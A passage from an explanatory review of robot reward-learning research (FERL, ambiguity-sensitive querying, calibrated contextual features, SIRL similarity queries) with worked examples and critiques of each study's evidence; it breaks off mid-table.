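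FERL learned from up to ten traces and a push, and deep IRL from up to ten demonstrations. A trace had 31 states on average and a demonstration 61. (*Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the earlier version of the paper, gives 39 states per trace.)

In the offline tests, the true reward depended on height alone, on height and closeness to the laptop, or on both of these and closeness to a person, always with equal weights. FERL used up to 10 traces per feature plus one, two or three demonstrations. Deep IRL used up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, averaging 64 states each. In the hardest task, that gave deep IRL about 1,920 states and FERL about 1,120.

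The researchers measured three things:

- **Reward error.** They rescaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 and computed its mean squared difference from the true reward on the same 10,000 states they had used to test the features.
- **Behavior.** They planned paths for 100 random pairs of start and goal under each learned reward and scored them with the true reward.
- **Likelihood.** They planned 100 paths with the true reward and calculated how probable each learned reward made them under the Boltzmann model.

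| Test | Reward error | Behavior | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature missing, taught by an expert | FERL lower | FERL better | FERL higher |
| One feature missing, taught by novices | FERL lower | Not measured | Not measured |
| One feature in total, taught by an expert | Deep IRL also low with enough data | Similar | Similar |
| Two or three features, taught by an expert | FERL lower | FERL better | FERL higher |
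| One to three features, taught by novices | No significant overall difference | Not measured | Not measured |

With one feature missing, FERL had lower reward error than deep IRL at every amount of data (p < .0001). FERL's error fell steadily as the number of traces increased. Deep IRL's error did not fall steadily with more data, and it depended heavily on which demonstrations the method received. Maps of the learned rewards showed that deep IRL had learned the rough location of the laptop or the person, but not a good trade-off between the features.

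The novice tests used features that the 12 participants had taught with a mouse in simulation. When the robot was missing one feature, FERL with these novice-taught features still had lower reward error than deep IRL trained on an expert's demonstrations on the real arm (p < .0001). When all the features came from novices, FERL had no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the features, partly from teaching with a mouse.

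One imperfect feature adds limited error to the combined reward. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and a taught feature has a mean squared error of e. If the robot adds it to a perfect known feature with equal weight, the total runs from 0 to 2. Rescaling that total to run from 0 to 1 halves every error, so the reward's mean squared error is e/4. With three taught features and the correct weights, the reward's error is e/3 if the features' errors are unrelated and e if they are identical. Deep IRL also benefited from the perfect known feature in the online tests, so this calculation doesn't explain the whole difference between the two novice results.

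### What favored each method

Deep IRL had nearly twice as many states as FERL, and the researchers chose informative demonstrations for it, varying the starts and goals and focusing some on a single feature. In the novice tests, it also had the advantage of an expert teacher on real hardware. So FERL's success with one missing feature is fairly strong evidence that feature traces can be more useful than the same number of demonstrations.

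However, the true reward was always a weighted sum of the features that FERL had, which is the form FERL assumes. Deep IRL had to learn both the features and that the reward was a weighted sum of them. In the offline tests, FERL also received every relevant feature and no irrelevant ones. When there was only one feature, FERL had only the sign of its weight left to learn from the demonstration, because rescaling the reward removes the weight's size.

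The number of states is also a poor measure of what the person provides, because a trace puts all its states in order, whereas a demonstration is evidence only about the path as a whole. Traces also have a real advantage on a test that covers the arm's whole reach, because they start in states the robot should avoid, which good demonstrations seldom visit. But FERL differs from deep IRL in both its data and its model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

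The behavior results suggest that the practical advantage was smaller than the reward errors imply. In the online tests with expert traces, after accounting for the other factors, the choice of method explained about 36% of the remaining variation in reward error but only about 2% of the remaining variation in behavior. (These percentages follow from the published F statistics, 335.5 with 595 degrees of freedom and 15.0 with 596.) Some starts and goals are much harder than others, which adds variation to the behavior scores. A robot heading to a goal also may never enter the states where deep IRL's reward was worst.

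The 600 paths in the behavior test also apparently came from only six learned rewards. The test used 100 pairs of start and goal for each of three tasks and two methods, which implies one reward for each method and task. The 100 paths from a single reward share its errors, so the small p-value (.0001) is not evidence that a different set of traces or demonstrations would have given the same result. This matters particularly for deep IRL, whose rewards varied widely with the demonstrations.

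The baseline may have been weak. Like FERL, it used one planned path per demonstration to estimate what the current reward predicts. That is probably enough to fit a few weights, but it gives a network of about 20,000 parameters no direct evidence about states that neither the demonstration nor the planned path visits. The researchers tried an alternative, a weighted sum of random features, and it did worse. They tried only a few training settings for each method.

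The novices only taught features. An expert gave the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights, because these were too difficult to give in the simulator. No participant went through the whole loop of pushing the arm, responding to a request for traces and seeing the robot change its path.

### When a weighted sum is too weak

A linear reward has few weights, so a robot can learn them from one push or a handful of demonstrations. The robot can also update them quickly enough to learn during a task, and a person can read the resulting reward. *Asking Smarter Questions*, a 2026 paper on preference queries, still uses a linear reward, whether the features come from an engineer, a learning algorithm or a language model.

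The reward is restricted to a weighted sum of the features, but the features themselves can be complicated, as the one for closeness to a person is. Their weighted sum can therefore describe rewards that no weighted sum of the raw coordinates could.

A weighted sum of features fails when the importance of one feature depends on another. For example, a person may mind the cup being near the laptop only when the cup is full. With one feature for "near" and another for "full", moving the cup near the laptop changes the reward by the weight on "near", whether or not the cup is full. No choice of weights can make that change negative for a full cup and zero for an empty one.

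A linear reward can capture this interaction if one of its features represents "near and full", the kind of conjunction that FIRL builds. A person can also teach such a feature directly if the network's inputs include the state of the cup. When Ngui and colleagues taught their feature for open cups to a network that represents the scene as a graph of objects, the network had almost no error for the closed cup.

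A weighted sum also lets a large enough improvement in one feature make up for any loss in another. If closeness and length both have a weight of −1, the robot will accept 1.9 more units of closeness to save 2 units of length. A separate constraint would be better for someone who never wants coffee above the laptop.

Summing a feature over time causes a related problem. A closeness of 0.3 in one state counts the same as a closeness of 0.03 in each of ten states, but a person may care only about how close the cup gets at its closest point. Capturing that preference requires a feature of the whole trajectory, such as the maximum closeness. Feature traces can't teach such a feature directly because they rank individual states.

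A weight also cannot correct the shape of a feature. Suppose the true weight on closeness is −1, but the robot has learned the square of closeness from its traces. A weight of −3 then gives the right penalty twenty centimetres from the laptop, but three times the right penalty directly above it.

A more flexible combination could handle some of these cases but would need more data. Adding a product for every pair of features raises the number of weights from 3 to 6 for three features, and from 10 to 55 for ten, which is still far fewer than a deep reward network has. Bobu and colleagues note that FERL would also work with a nonlinear reward, but they tested it only with linear ones, so it is unclear how many demonstrations a nonlinear reward would need.

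## Asking about features that demonstrations leave unclear

A robot can have the right features and still fail to learn their weights from a few demonstrations. Someone carrying a cup across a table may want to keep it upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from other people, but doing all four at once is hard. If the cup's distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations, ordinary IRL infers that the person cares little about it. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which Merker and colleagues published in May 2026, has the robot ask about the laptop first.

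### Weight times attention

ASQ replaces the single β of the Boltzmann model with one for each feature:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖΦₖ(τ))

The weight θᵢ measures how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ measures how closely they attended to it while demonstrating. As with a single β, only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the prediction, so a weight of 10 with an attention of 0.1 predicts the same behavior as a weight of 1 with an attention of 1.

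Suppose the direct path has length 2 and runs over the laptop, while a detour has length 3 and passes 2 units farther from it. Length has a weight of −1 and full attention. With either pair of values for distance, the exponent is 2 − 3 = −1 for the detour and −2 for the direct path, so the person takes the detour 73% of the time. If the only detour has length 6, they take it 12% of the time with either pair.

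| Weight on distance | Attention | Person takes the short detour | Person takes the long detour | Better path when the detour is long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 73% | 12% | Detour |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 12% | Direct |

The robot should plan with the weight alone, because the person's lapses of attention are not part of what they want. With a weight of 10, the long detour scores 20 − 6 = 14 and the direct path scores −2, so the robot should take the detour. With a weight of 1, the detour scores −4 and the direct path still scores −2, so the robot should go straight over the laptop. A second scene doesn't help here because the product stays the same in every scene, although a second scene was enough to separate the two unknown weights in the earlier example with closeness and length.

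Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide behavior into a reward and a *planner*, the rule a person uses to turn the reward into actions, and show that any reward fits any behavior if the planner is free to vary. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because someone who maximizes a reward and someone who minimizes its negative behave the same, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. A learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't learn from their behavior. ASQ assumes that attention is never negative, and that people attend to a feature when the robot asks about it.

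### Variation as a sign of neglect

Robotics researchers have long used consistency across demonstrations to find out what matters in a task. Calinon, Guenter and Billard, in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, give the example of picking up a ball and dropping it into a basket. The basket stays in one place, but the ball starts somewhere different each time. In every demonstration, the hand is in the same position relative to the ball when it grasps it, and in the same absolute position when it lets go. *Shades of Success* (2026) still uses this kind of consistency to judge how well a robot has carried out a task.

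In that work, the robot can ignore a quantity that varies, but for Merker and colleagues, the robot has to find out whether the person doesn't care about that quantity or neglected it.

ASQ first computes the variance of each feature's total across the demonstrations. A variance of 0.5 might be high for one feature and normal for another, so the researchers built reference distributions from simulated demonstrators. For every possible set of attended features, they set attention to 80 for those features and zero for the rest, and generated 20 demonstrations. They repeatedly drew 10 of the 20 and recorded each feature's variance. This gives each feature two distributions of variance, one for when demonstrators attend to it and one for when they don't.

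The algorithm then picks the most probable set of neglected features:

P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × P(variance₁ | attended or not) × … × P(varianceₖ | attended or not)

Suppose the observed variance in the cup's tilt is five times as likely if the person attended to tilt as if they neglected it, and the observed variance in distance to the laptop is six times as likely if they neglected that distance. If the likelihood of the data when nothing is neglected is set to 1, the likelihood is 6 when only the laptop is neglected, 0.2 when only tilt is, and 1.2 when both are. If all four possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person neglected only the laptop is 6 / 8.4, or about 71%.

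The prior P(set) comes from a language model. In the experiments, GPT-5.2 judged one feature at a time, and the algorithm dropped any feature the model classified as unnecessary for the task. This prevents pointless questions about the distance to an apple. But the model was instructed to judge by what "a typical human" would consider necessary and to reject a feature in unclear cases. The robot might therefore never ask about an owner's unusual wish, such as keeping the cup away from a particular vase.

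### Refitting with two levels of trust

The robot names the feature in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations, but assumes that attention was low on the neglected features and high on the others in the original demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones.

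The effect shows up in the gradient. For each feature, a demonstration's contribution is now

βᵢ × (demonstrated feature total − expected feature total)

If low attention is 0.1 and high attention is 1, the ten original demonstrations have a combined multiplier of 10 × 0.1 = 1 on the laptop's weight, and the three new ones have 3 × 1 = 3. If every demonstration had the same attention level, the ten careless original ones would outweigh the three careful new ones. Merker and colleagues chose the actual attention levels by testing values on simulated demonstrations.

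### Results in simulation

The simulated seven-jointed arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of four features, then up to five more while attending only to the features the robot asked about. To score a learned reward, the researchers averaged the true reward of the 20 test trajectories with the highest learned reward, then divided that average by the range of true rewards in the test set.

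ASQ did better than asking about randomly chosen features, whichever single feature the demonstrator had ignored. It also did better when the demonstrator had ignored two features, though by how much depended on the pair. When the demonstrator ignored height above the table, the reward was already good before any questions, because trajectories that did well on the other three features also tended to stay close to the table. Adding four irrelevant objects did not remove ASQ's advantage, because the language model filtered them out.

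These tests favor the method in that the simulated demonstrator either attended to a feature fully or ignored it, and the reference distributions came from demonstrators of the same kind. A real person's attention may fall anywhere in between, or change during a movement.

### Twelve people and a Franka arm

For the user study, Merker and colleagues recruited six women and six men with moderate experience of robots. Each guided a real Franka arm by hand under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first moved according to its current reward so that the person could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, every participant gave three demonstrations for each of two features, distance to a person and distance to the laptop, for a total of 216 demonstrations.

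The original demonstrations were a fixed set, and the feature the robot named was always the right one. The study therefore tested the question and the refitting, but not whether neglected features can be detected from variance.

| Request | Attention levels in the refit | Average change in normalized reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the feature | Different for old and new demonstrations | +0.021 |
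| Names the feature | Equal | −0.017 |
| Shows the robot's movement | Equal | −0.016 |
| No guidance | Equal | −0.018 |

The first row is significantly better than the last two (p < .001), although the gain of 0.021 is only about 2% of the range of rewards in the test set. The gain came from the different attention levels. With equal levels (second row), demonstrations that followed a named feature made the reward worse by about as much as the other demonstrations did. When the researchers applied the different levels in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant (p ≥ .183). So the study provides good evidence that the refitting helps but little evidence that naming the feature led to more useful demonstrations, though 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

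Merker and colleagues reply that the refitting is justified only if the robot has told people what to attend to. Participants' reports about their own demonstrations partly support this. When the robot named the feature, they reported emphasizing it in 23 of 24 tasks, and in 12 of those they emphasized nothing else. After watching the robot move, they reported emphasizing only other features in 9 of 24 tasks. But people who got no guidance reported emphasizing the right feature in 20 of 24 tasks, always along with others. The experimenters had just reminded them of all four goals, and an owner at home would not get that reminder.

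Because every participant was told to care about all four features, the study also can't show whether ASQ distinguishes neglect from indifference. Someone who doesn't mind the cup passing over the laptop might still keep it away when the robot asks them to focus on the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

### Low variance without attention

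A feature can also stay constant because the scene leaves no room for it to vary. In the example with the long detour, a person who completely ignores the laptop takes the detour only 2% of the time, because it is long, and the variance of the distance feature is 0.07. A person who attends to the laptop, with a weight and attention of 1, takes the detour 12% of the time, and the variance is 0.42. The feature therefore varies less when the person neglects it than when they attend to it, which is the opposite of the assumption behind ASQ.

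Reference distributions can correct for this if they come from the same scene, because they would show that a variance of 0.07 is typical of neglect. If the laptop is so far away that no sensible path comes near it, the distributions for attention and neglect coincide, and the variance doesn't indicate whether the person cares about the laptop. But Merker and colleagues built their references from trajectories with 5,000 different pairs of start and goal. A person who always carries the cup from the same shelf to the same table would produce less variation than those trajectories on every feature, and the robot could mistake this for attention.

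The paper notes that some features stay constant or are hard to demonstrate, such as when an obstacle is at the edge of the robot's reach. But its experiments simulate only inattention, and it has no separate test for a scene that hides a feature. It also assumes that variances are independent once attention is known, which may not hold. If the laptop sits next to a person, keeping away from the person is enough to make the distance to the laptop consistent.

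Older work on consistency avoided part of this problem by collecting demonstrations "in slightly different conditions" (Calinon and Billard, *Statistical learning by imitation of competing constraints*). If the ball in the basket task never moved, the hand's absolute position and its position relative to the ball would be equally consistent across demonstrations.

A learner can also choose the environment for the next demonstration. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a maze with three possible goals, where the expert always walks to the nearest one. In a fixed maze, more demonstrations would never reveal the other two. Their algorithm picks the next maze by predicting where its current reward estimate will do worst. After three mazes, it had found all the goals and most of the dangerous squares. A household robot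 could similarly ask for the laptop to be put in the way before the next demonstration. This would expose a feature that the original scene had hidden, but the person could still neglect it when demonstrating.

### What people do when the robot names a feature

If the robot says it is uncertain about the laptop, people may keep much further from it than they want. The robot would then overestimate the weight on the laptop feature, because it cannot distinguish a person who attends to the laptop twice as much as it assumes from one who cares about it twice as much.

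On average, participants in the Franka study did not exaggerate a feature when the robot named it. Higher values of the distance features mean the cup stayed further away. The average for distance to the laptop was 0.380 when the robot named that feature and 0.378 with no guidance, and the averages for distance to the person were 0.418 and 0.412. But participants differed much more when the robot named the feature. The standard deviation rose from 0.062 to 0.137 for the laptop and from 0.022 to 0.099 for the person.

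Merker and colleagues think people understood the sentence in two ways. Some showed a safe working distance and came closer than they had without guidance. Others moved as far away as they could. These opposite errors cancel in the average over 12 people, but a robot usually learns from one owner and would get one error or the other. The researchers suggest showing a picture of the intended behavior along with the name.

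Naming one feature also made people less careful about the others. In the task about distance to the person, the spread in distance to the laptop was 3.4 times as large as with no guidance. This supports the low attention that ASQ assigns to the other features in the new demonstrations.

### Comparisons instead of new demonstrations

ASQ requires more work from someone who already found the feature hard to demonstrate. In October 2026, the same researchers proposed using preference queries instead, in *Asking Smarter Questions*. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the queries it expects to be most informative, which are mainly about the neglected features.

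In simulation, this method scored 13.0% higher after five queries than the standard one, which starts from everything the demonstrations seemed to imply. But if the robot wrongly classifies a feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and does worse until answers to its queries replace that estimate.

The robot can also tell the person to consider only the neglected feature when answering. In simulations with one neglected feature, this helped for the first few queries, but then the learned reward got worse. The robot could learn from the answers that distance to the laptop mattered, but not how to balance it against other features. Some of the 12 participants in the accompanying study also objected to considering one feature alone, and one "liked balancing" the features. The instruction still improved the learned reward after ten queries (p < .001) and lowered the reported workload.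 As in the Franka study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis of which feature was neglected.

Participants rated the physical demand of answering queries at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for guiding the arm in the earlier study. Overall workload was 17.4 compared with 24.2, but this difference was not significant.

### Correcting the scene

Another proposal from October 2026 uses changes to the scene as corrections. Ngui and colleagues taught a robot to avoid a laptop by moving the laptop. Their robot repeats the same movement while a person rearranges the objects in a virtual scene until the movement is acceptable. Unlike a push, moving an object can't be mistaken for a correction to the arm's posture or the length of its path.

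People can also use edits to express preferences that they can't express by pushing the arm. If a cup and a laptop are on the table, moving the arm doesn't change the distance between them, but moving the cup does.

The model that learned best from edits uses positions relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop ten centimetres left has the same effect as moving the hand ten centimetres right. In the simplest test, with a laptop to avoid and no misleading cup beside it, this model learned consistent features from both arm movements and edits. FERL's network learned the feature from arm movements, but from edits it learned only small regions of high value above the laptop.

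An edit also creates variation that a fixed scene lacks, but it is still somewhat ambiguous when the moved object was near several things. Moving the laptop away from the robot's path may also move it away from a glass of water, and the person may have cared about either.

ASQ is meant to find the weights, but edits don't yet determine them. Ngui and colleagues plan to learn the weights from edits that stop as soon as the movement becomes acceptable. Suppose the alternative to the direct path is a detour two units longer, and length has a weight of −1. If the person stops moving the laptop when the closeness total on the direct path has fallen to 0.5, then 0.5 units of closeness are about as bad as 2 units of length, so closeness has a weight of about −4. The calculation works only if the person stops as soon as the direct path becomes acceptable. If they push the laptop to the far end of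 the table to be safe, the edit shows that closeness matters, but not how much.

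## Features whose importance depends on the situation

A person may want a robot to keep its hand away from a stove only when the stove is hot. A fixed weight on distance to the stove would be wrong for either the hot stove or the cold one. The robot could learn a separate reward for each case, but then the person would have to teach it again whenever something in the kitchen changed, even though they care about safety as much as before.

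*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) instead builds the effect of the heat into the feature, so that the feature's weight can stay the same. The paper is an earlier version of *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*.

### Reshaping a feature

The robot starts with ordinary features, such as horizontal distance to the stove, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the *base features*. A *calibrated feature* is a learned function that takes one base feature φᵢ and the whole state s, and returns a new value from 0 to 1:

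φ′ᵢ(s) = fᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

The reward is the usual weighted sum, with these new values in place of the base features.

The *context* is the part of the state that changes how much a feature matters, here the stove's heat. Nobody has to specify which numbers in the state make up the context, because each function receives the whole state.

For their simulations, the researchers wrote down what each function should be. If φ is the distance to the stove and c is its heat, the true value is 1 when c = 0. When c is above 0, it is

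(φ + 1)² + 2(c − 1)² − 3

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1.

| Distance to the stove | Stove off | Heat 0.1 | Heat 0.5 | Heat 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (directly above) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a person cares equally about the stove and a laptop, so both weights are 1, and the laptop feature does not depend on context. Position A is 0.5 from the stove and 0.9 from the laptop, while position B is 1 from the stove and 0.6 from the laptop. With the stove off, A scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and B scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the robot chooses A. At full heat, A's score drops to 0.9 and B's stays at 1.6, so the robot chooses B. With the base features, A would score 1.4 and B 1.6 at every temperature. Other weights on the base features could make the robot prefer A, but also at every temperature.

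A second person might put a weight of only 0.25 on the stove. At full heat, A then scores 0.9 and B scores 0.85, so the robot stays at A. The same calibrated feature works for both people, and only the weights differ.

One could also describe the first person's behavior as a weight that rises with the heat. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) takes this approach and translates the context and a set of stored rules into numerical preferences for a navigation policy. But a weight can't change a feature's shape, and in the last column of the table the value stays at zero for more than half the range, then climbs steeply.

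An older approach switches features on and off. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that should usually ignore the speed of cars in the next lane. But at a crosswalk, a neighboring car that brakes may be the only sign of a hidden pedestrian. The method predicts from human annotations which features matter in each situation, then trains a model to ignore the rest. Because a feature is either on or off, this approach can't give it intermediate importance, for example when a stove is warm rather than hot or cold.

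### Asking where a feature is better respected

To learn a calibrated feature, the robot uses *contextual feature queries*. It shows the person two states and asks which one better respects a single feature, given the context. The person can choose either state or answer that they are equal. A preference query, by contrast, covers all the features at once. A person may dislike both states and still say which one better respects the feature for the stove.

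The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability P that the person picks the first state, with the calibrated feature in place of the reward. If y is 1 when they pick the first state, 0 when they pick the second and 0.5 when they answer "equal", each answer adds

−y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P)

to the loss. The researchers multiply this by 10 for "equal" answers, then average over all answers. They also add a very small penalty on large outputs.

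The table covers three queries about a robot hand that is either directly above a stove or far from it. It compares the loss for plain distance (0 above, 1 far away) with the loss for a calibrated feature that is 0 above the hot stove and 1 in the other three states.

| First state | Second state | Answer | Loss, plain distance | Loss, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above a cold stove | Above a hot stove | First | 0.69 | 0.31 |
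| Above a hot stove | Far from a hot stove | Second | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Above a cold stove | Far from a cold stove | Equal | 8.13 | 6.93 |

The first answer raises the feature's value above the cold stove but doesn't make the feature flat. A network could satisfy the first two answers and still give a higher value far from the cold stove than above it. The "equal" answer rules this out. "Equal" answers also identify inputs that should have no effect, for instance when two states differ only in the sharpness of the utensil the robot is holding.

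Each function is a network with three layers of 32 units. With the base feature and 23 state values as inputs, it has about 3,000 adjustable parameters and is trained on around 100 answers. The base feature helps because it gives the network a meaningful distance to start from, whereas FERL's network had to learn one from traces.

### Simulated tests

The simulated arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Of the 23 state inputs, twelve described the position and orientation of the arm's hand, and nine gave the positions of a laptop, a stove and a person. The other two described the context. They were the stove's heat and a property of the carried object (the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness). Each task had three features, which for the cup were its tilt and the distances to the stove and laptop.

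The baselines trained one network on several preferences at once, a design adapted from *Task-Induced Representation Learning* (2022). The network reduced the state to seven numbers, and each training preference had its own reward computed from them. The researchers tried 1, 10, 25 and 50 training preferences.

Every method trained on 100 queries when one feature depended on context, and on 300 when all three did. These were contextual feature queries for the calibrated features and preference queries for the baselines. Each method then learned ten new rewards with different weights from a few more preference queries. The score was the share of test pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly. The table averages the published results, using the best baseline in each test.

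| Features that depend on context | Preference queries | Calibrated features | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 80.1% | 68.3% |
| One | 10 | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| All three | 5 | 80.3% | 73.7% |
| All three | 10 | 83.2% | 75.8% |

The largest gain was 14.9 percentage points, for the stove feature in the block task. When all three features depended on context, the gains at five queries ranged from 3.9 to 9.3 points. Calibrated features did no worse in these harder tests. The gap narrowed because the baselines improved, probably as a result of having three times as much training data. With only 100 queries, a baseline with 50 training preferences had just two answers from which to learn each preference.

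Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that the baselines needed ten times as many preference queries to reach the same accuracy, not counting training queries. If a baseline needs 50 preference queries where calibrated features need 5, adding 100 training queries to each brings the totals for a first reward to 150 and 105. The difference in total queries grows as the robot learns more rewards, because it can reuse the calibrated features. In these tests, the calibrated features worked best when the researchers left them unchanged while fitting new weights.

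The baselines had some advantages, including a more flexible reward and the ability to keep adjusting the shared network. But the true rewards were always weighted sums of three calibrated features, which is the form the new method assumes, and the method started with the correct base features. In the single-feature tests, it was also given the feature to calibrate. The simulations did not compare the method with a weighted sum of the base features alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from calibration rather than from starting with good features.

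The score is also an imperfect guide to how a robot would behave. The researchers drew the two states in each test pair at random, so the stove was usually hotter in one than in the other. A robot carrying a cup can choose where to put its hand but usually not how hot the stove is, so it needs to rank hand positions at a given temperature. Tien and colleagues also found that a reward can rank held-out pairs well and still fail when a robot optimizes it, and the researchers did not test for that here.

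### A stove that is exactly off

Some of the learned features were wrong in the case that motivated the method. When the stove was off, the feature should not have varied with distance, but the learned one did. The learned laptop feature also varied with distance when the cup was empty. When the cup was full, it was low almost everywhere, including at the edge of the robot's reach, where it should have been high.

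Forsey-Smerek and colleagues blame random sampling, which can miss important parts of the state space. Here it almost never produced a stove that was fully off, because the simulator drew the heat from a continuous range between 0 and 1. In their formulas, the true value directly above the stove is 0 even at a heat of 0.01, and it jumps to 1 only when the heat is exactly 0. Almost every example with a nearly cold stove therefore trained the network to treat distance as important.

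The feature for height above the table supports this explanation. Its true value is 1 at every height for any block lighter than about 0.18 on the weight scale, so the training data contained many examples of the flat region. The learned feature was nearly flat when the robot carried nothing.

More examples with the stove off would probably fix the problem. The researchers saw no such failure in their later user study, which used eight fixed heat levels. They also suggest choosing queries more carefully, or collecting dense data within one important context, perhaps with something like feature traces.

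Smooth models should have less trouble when preferences change gradually, and an exoskeleton study gives some evidence that preferences can change this way. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026), nine healthy adults rated assistance settings and compared each with the previous one. Six tried ankle assistance at three walking speeds, and six tried elbow assistance with different loads and amounts of prior exercise (three people did both). On average, a person's preferences were more alike in similar conditions than in distant ones.

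The researchers used this pattern to share answers between conditions. Their model is a Gaussian process, like the one Levine and colleagues used, in which an answer counts for more when its setting and condition are both similar to those being predicted. They checked it against a map of each person's preferences fitted to all the data from one condition. With five settings tried per condition, the correlation with that map was 0.720 for the ankle and 0.526 for the elbow, compared with 0.644 and 0.476 when the model learned each condition separately.

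With 16 or more settings per condition, sharing gave a slightly lower correlation for the elbow than separate learning did. The test may favor separate learning there, because the researchers had also fitted the reference maps separately, each from 26 settings, and 20 settings already included most of those. Sharing still predicted held-out answers better.

Sharing clearly hurt in simulations where preferences in different conditions were unrelated. Averaged over different amounts of data, the correlation with the true preferences was 0.123 lower than with separate learning. A robot in a kitchen could face both kinds of change, since someone may want more distance as the stove heats up but stop caring once it is off.

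### Twelve people and a drawer of utensils

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues recruited seven women and five men, aged 22 to 65, to test whether people could answer contextual feature queries. Each participant practised on 50 queries, then taught two features with 100 queries each. One feature was how a stove's heat should affect the hand's distance from it, and the other was how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. The researchers expected 100 queries to take eight to ten minutes.

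They then trained one version of each feature on the first 25 answers, one on the first 50 and one on all 100. Participants inspected these and the base feature without knowing which was which. The screen showed thousands of possible hand positions, colored by the feature's value, and a slider changed the heat or the utensil. Participants rated each version on four questions about how well it matched their preference, for a total score between 4 and 28, and ranked the versions from 1 (best) to 4.

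| Answers used | Rating, stove | Rating, person | Average rank, both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base feature) | 13.67 | 10.92 | 3.29 |
| 25 | 18.25 | 20.50 | 2.92 |
| 50 | 22.58 | 22.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 22.58 | 22.83 | 1.79 |

All the calibrated versions were rated significantly higher than the base feature, and versions with 50 answers did better than those with 25 (p < .05 for each). Going from 50 to 100 answers added little, and for the stove, the 50-answer version ranked slightly higher.

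The base feature was easy to beat because its map didn't change when participants moved the slider, and they had just spent several minutes explaining how it should change. The difference between the 25-answer and 50-answer versions is more informative, because both responded to context. It suggests people can notice when a learned feature fits their wishes less well, which the FERL study did not test.

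They were judging colored maps, though, and no robot acted on the features. The stove and the person also stayed in the same place throughout, so the maps couldn't show whether a feature was wrongly tied to a spot on the counter. Ngui and colleagues found this kind of error by moving their laptop.

### How much people differ

Before answering the queries, participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted. For the utensil, six of the 12 gave the general rule that sharper utensils should stay further from the person, and the other six gave five variants of it. For the stove, seven wanted more distance as the heat rose, and the other five gave their own variants.

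These counts probably overstate the disagreement. A single reviewer grouped the answers, putting general statements together and separating detailed ones. The reviewer put two people who wrote that spoons and spatulas are equally sharp in their own group, although everyone in the largest group might have agreed with them. But people who gave general answers could also have disagreed in ways that nobody wrote down.

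Some differences were real, however. One participant wanted the hand at least half a countertop away whenever the stove was on at all, the kind of sudden change that the simulated features missed. Another wanted more distance from a hotter stove "except when there's a spatula in hand". A calibrated feature can represent that exception because its input includes the utensil, but the robot would need queries that vary both the heat and the utensil to learn it. With the stove off, one participant's learned map was flat, while another's still had low values directly above the stove.

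A test with one correct answer for everybody can't measure such differences. In one task from *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalized robots, the robot is told that a mug has just come out of the microwave, and it should therefore pick the mug up by the handle. The benchmark fixes that preference in advance and tests whether the robot can infer it from the context. Such inferences would be a sensible starting point in a new home, but the robot would still have to learn from its owner where they are wrong.

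Contextual feature queries work only when a person can understand the base features. A person can say whether a robot respects "distance to the stove", but can't answer the same question about the fourth of seven numbers in a network. So the robot needs a list of named features before it can ask, and calibration can't add a feature missing from that list. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the list.

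## Learning a shared representation from judgments of similarity

A person may dislike the way a robot carries a mug without being able to say whether the problem is the mug's height, tilt or route. That person can't list the features for the robot, teach them one at a time or answer questions that name them. *SIRL*, short for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), proposes the *similarity query*, in which the robot shows three trajectories and the person picks the two that are most alike. The person can answer without listing any features.

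The answers train a network to turn each trajectory into a short list of numbers, its *embedding*. The robot then builds every later reward on the same embedding. Different rewards can depend on the same feature, such as the height at which the robot carries a mug. A person may want a favorite mug carried low one day in case it slips, and high on another because steam from a meal makes it hard for the robot to see.

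Asking people whether two trajectories are alike would be simpler, but each person would need a threshold for what counts as alike. Asking them to pick the two most similar trajectories out of three avoids this.

### Features without preferences

Suppose that only the cup's closeness to the laptop and its height matter. One person wants the cup low and far from the laptop, so both weights are −1. A second person also wants the cup low, but near the laptop to keep the rest of the table clear, so their weights are +1 for closeness and −1 for height.

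| Trajectory | Closeness | Height | Reward, first person | Reward, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
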